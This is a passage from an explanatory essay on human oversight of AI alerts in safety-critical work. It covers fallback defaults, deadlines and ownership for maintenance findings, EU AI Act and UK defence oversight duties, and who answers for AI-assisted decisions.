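Stopping is not always safe. A pilot cannot stop an aircraft in mid-air, so the default may be to continue on basic instruments without the AI. A nurse who cannot resolve a warning can call a doctor to the bedside. The UK Ministry of Defence's AI policy, JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), tells teams to consider carefully how a system behaves when it fails, with options to "fail safe" or "fail operational". The Human Factors and Ergonomics Society recommends a safe fallback state for high-consequence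 systems.

For a planned strike on a fixed building, the safe default is to hold fire. The hazard is that the building is a school, F is the harm from a needless delay and M is the harm from hitting the school. In the earlier invented list, one in 120 records with an alert was wrong. At that rate, holding fire until someone has checked the record is the better choice if hitting a school is more than 119 times as bad as a short delay. Few people would dispute that it is when the building cannot move, though a delay could do far more harm if the target were a missile launcher about to fire.

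The Flight Safety Foundation suggests that fallback procedures should also cover contradictory findings and low-confidence outputs, and that organisations should test the AI's behaviour in emergencies before deployment. A default that nobody has rehearsed can create new hazards, for instance if the crew does not know that the automatic shutdown has started and tries to restart the pump.

### Deadlines for findings from equipment in service

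Engineers who study stored data need the same kind of procedure, with time limits of days instead of seconds. Each finding should have an owner, a deadline and a record of the decision.

Suppose that on 1 March an AI flags a worn bearing in a pump. Engineers judge that the bearing is unlikely to fail within 120 days. A new one takes 60 days to arrive and 5 days to fit, so they have to decide by day 55, which is 25 April. If they want to inspect the bearing first, the 10-day inspection has to begin by 15 April. An inspection at the regular overhaul on 10 May might give a better answer, but by then it would be too late to order and fit a new bearing within the 120 days.

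The owner should be a named engineer with the authority to take the pump out of service. If the finding is assigned to "maintenance", everyone in the department can assume that somebody else is dealing with it. The Flight Safety Foundation suggests that organisations define who owns model performance, data quality, human review, escalation, the decision and follow-through on corrective action. Several people may hold these roles, so it is even more important that one of them is responsible for closing the finding.

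The record should let another engineer reconstruct the decision. For the bearing, it could read: "Vibration up 20 percent since January. Raw recording checked on 4 March. Bearing ordered. Run at 80 percent load until the overhaul on 10 May. Stop at once if vibration rises by another 10 percent." It would also give the engineer's name, the version of the AI and the age of the data.

A decision not to act on a warning needs a recorded reason as much as a decision to act does. A colleague can check a reason such as "Sensor replaced on 27 February, second sensor shows no change". "No time" is also useful, because it shows managers that the schedule overrode the warning. The record has to be in the system that decision-makers use, unlike the analyst's note about the Minab school. These records also help evaluators work out later which warnings prevented a failure.

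Deadlines have little effect if the AI produces findings faster than people can deal with them. If it produces 40 a month and the engineers close 30, the backlog reaches 120 after a year, and a new finding waits about four months for attention. The plant then has to hire more engineers, raise the alert threshold or deal first with the findings that have the highest expected cost. It also needs a default for overdue findings, such as running the pump at reduced load until somebody decides.

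### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act covers several parts of this procedure. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, suppliers must design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, detect malfunctions, interpret its outputs and stay aware of automation bias. They must also be able to override an output or stop the system in a safe state.

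The article sets no minimum time for any of this. A regulator could argue that oversight is not effective if the operator has only 20 seconds, but a supplier could reply that the operator has every ability on the list. Stopping the AI safely also does not make the equipment safe, since switching off the reactor's AI does not fix a failing pump.

Article 14 requires a second opinion only when an AI identifies people from a distance by biometric features such as their faces. At least two competent people must then separately confirm the result before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive this rule as disproportionate for police, migration, border and asylum work.

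Organisations that use high-risk AI also have duties, according to the European Commission's *Article 26* page. They must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If they control the input data, they must ensure it is relevant and sufficiently representative. If they have reason to think the AI presents a risk, they must suspend its use and inform the supplier and the authorities without undue delay. They must keep the AI's logs for a period suited to the AI's purpose, and at least six months. Six months would be far too short for a pump that fails once in several years.

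None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to apply in August 2026, or in August 2027 for AI in regulated products. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act and 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by Annex I.

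A supplier that has lawfully sold even one unit of a high-risk system before the relevant date can keep selling that model without meeting the new duties until it changes the design significantly. This spares suppliers from recertifying products already in use, but it may also discourage them from improving old designs.

The Omnibus also narrowed the definition of a safety component, which helps determine whether an AI counts as high-risk. According to its explanatory text, an AI intended solely to assist users does not perform a safety function. A supplier could therefore describe a control-room AI as an assistant and argue that the duties do not apply. But the legal definition still includes any component whose failure endangers people or property, so the duties could apply if a plant relied on the assistant's alerts to detect failing pumps.

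The Act leaves civil aviation and defence largely to other rules. Its high-risk requirements do not apply directly to civil aviation, but the Commission must take them into account when it writes aviation rules. *Recital 24* excludes AI for military, defence and national security purposes altogether.

### What defence, aviation and nuclear guidance adds

JSP 936 is in some ways more specific than the AI Act. When an AI advises an operator, teams should identify other sources of the same information and where those sources come from, so that they can judge how strongly the AI influences the decision. When the AI supports an important or risky decision, an expert should carry out additional checks on its output. People who use AI to produce a document must state this in the document. Such a statement could have prompted questions about a report like the one on the Chinese ship's cargo.

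In this policy, "must" marks a compulsory requirement and "should" marks good practice. The policy requires naming who is ultimately responsible for the use of a system, and taking the system out of service for review if it behaves outside acceptable limits. It only recommends the alternative sources and the expert check. A commander in a hurry could therefore skip the two safeguards most likely to expose a wrong output and still comply with those rules.

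MOD sets no time for the decision either. It requires monitoring at an "appropriate" rate and leaves each team to work out what that means. The policy's cover note describes much of it as an ideal end state because many supporting tools are still in development. A year later, MOD's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025) described implementation as being at a formative stage. Senior officers responsible for AI in 17 defence organisations now make sure escalation routes exist, but they do not run the systems in operation. People closer to the operation would have to set deadlines for those routes.

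The Flight Safety Foundation reports that AI tools for aviation safety analysis lack clear routes to certification and approval. Its forum report suggests mandatory human review before an AI finding triggers a safety action. This is sensible when an analyst has weeks to review the finding. In a cockpit or control room, a mandatory review without a deadline could delay an urgent action, so the rule needs an exception or a default.

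Nuclear practice, which compares the time an action requires with the time available, is the most precise about time. The US regulator developed this method for manual actions, not AI alerts, so a plant has to add the AI's detection time and the age of its data to the comparison.

| Rules or guidance | Times they set | Time for the operator's decision |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Logs kept for at least six months; serious incidents reported immediately | Unspecified |
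| JSP 936 | Yearly assurance statements; monitoring at an appropriate rate | Unspecified |
| Flight Safety Foundation forum report | None; it asks for timely action | Unspecified |
| US nuclear method for manual actions | Time available and time demonstrated, for each action | Worked out for each action, but without AI in mind |

A general law could hardly set a fixed number of minutes, because the time budget may be seconds in a cockpit and months for a worn bearing. It could instead require each organisation to state its time budget, show that a typical crew can check the AI's output within it, and name the default if the crew runs out of time. The nuclear method shows that regulators can require this without setting one limit for everyone.

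### Authority without time or information

Giving a person the final say can do more to protect the organisation than the public. *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI*, a Financial Times column carried by The Straits Times, argues that people may have little real control when AI shortens a military decision from hours to minutes or seconds. It cites an experiment at Volvo Cars in which almost 30 percent of people let a semi-autonomous car drive straight into an object. The column concludes that an illusion of human control can be more dangerous than a clear lack of it.

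The person in charge may then take the blame for a failure that others designed into the system. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls this position the "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. *Evidencing responsibility for use of AI in safety critical systems*, by Ryan, Porter and colleagues, describes a similar idea, the "liability sink". A doctor given an AI recommendation may be blamed for following it if it is wrong and for ignoring it if it is right. The doctor did not create the recommendation and may not understand it well enough to prevent the harm.

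Responsibility for the design is spread across suppliers, data scientists, managers and regulators. Philosophers call this the problem of many hands. So many people contribute to the outcome that it is hard to say who is responsible, and some may escape blame while others take too much of it.

Ryan and colleagues argue that this gap in responsibility should be addressed, because clear responsibilities protect people from unfair blame and help organisations learn from accidents. They also cite an opposing view from the philosopher Munch, who notes that a gap could be welcome because it spares individuals unfair blame, and that handing decisions to AI can relieve people of a burden. Ryan and colleagues' position is more convincing for safety-critical systems, because nobody is obliged to make alerts earlier unless someone is accountable for late ones.

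A better reply to the critics is that human authority can be real if organisations provide what it requires. The column itself gives the example of airline pilots, who learn how their automation works and fails, and sometimes fly by hand to keep up their skills. JSP 936 also requires named people to answer for different contributions, such as the correctness of the training data, so that the operator is not solely responsible.

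Ryan and colleagues propose including diagrams of these responsibilities in the safety case, the documented argument that a system is acceptably safe. Each entry links someone to a decision, an action or an omission. They also distinguish several meanings of responsibility. An AI can be causally responsible for a missed alert, but only people can be morally answerable, meaning that others can fairly ask them to justify what they did. A person who is answerable may not be to blame, since they may have had a good reason.

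At the reactor, the supplier would answer for the AI's measured miss rate and the maintenance manager for the pressure sensor. The plant manager would answer for the alert threshold, the staffing and the time budget. The operator would answer for doing the check and acting on its result. Suppose an operator clears an alert because the motor current is normal, and the pump then fails. If the procedure prescribed that check and the reading was up to date, the operator can justify the decision, and investigators should turn to the people who chose the check.

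Having followed good practice can also help a defendant in court, at least where liability depends on fault. But Ryan and colleagues note that engineers do not yet agree on what counts as good practice for machine learning, although one database lists more than 400 standards. A company therefore cannot rely on having followed one of these standards and will need its own evidence that it reduced the risk.

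The time budget shows whether operators can actually use their authority to decide. Suppose an alert at the reactor appears 500 seconds after the pump begins to fail, and the latest decision time is 540 seconds. The operator needs 120 seconds to notice the alert and check the motor current but has only 40, which is too little time to use that authority well. The procedure should then order an immediate shutdown without a check, and the people who accepted such late detection should be accountable for the result.
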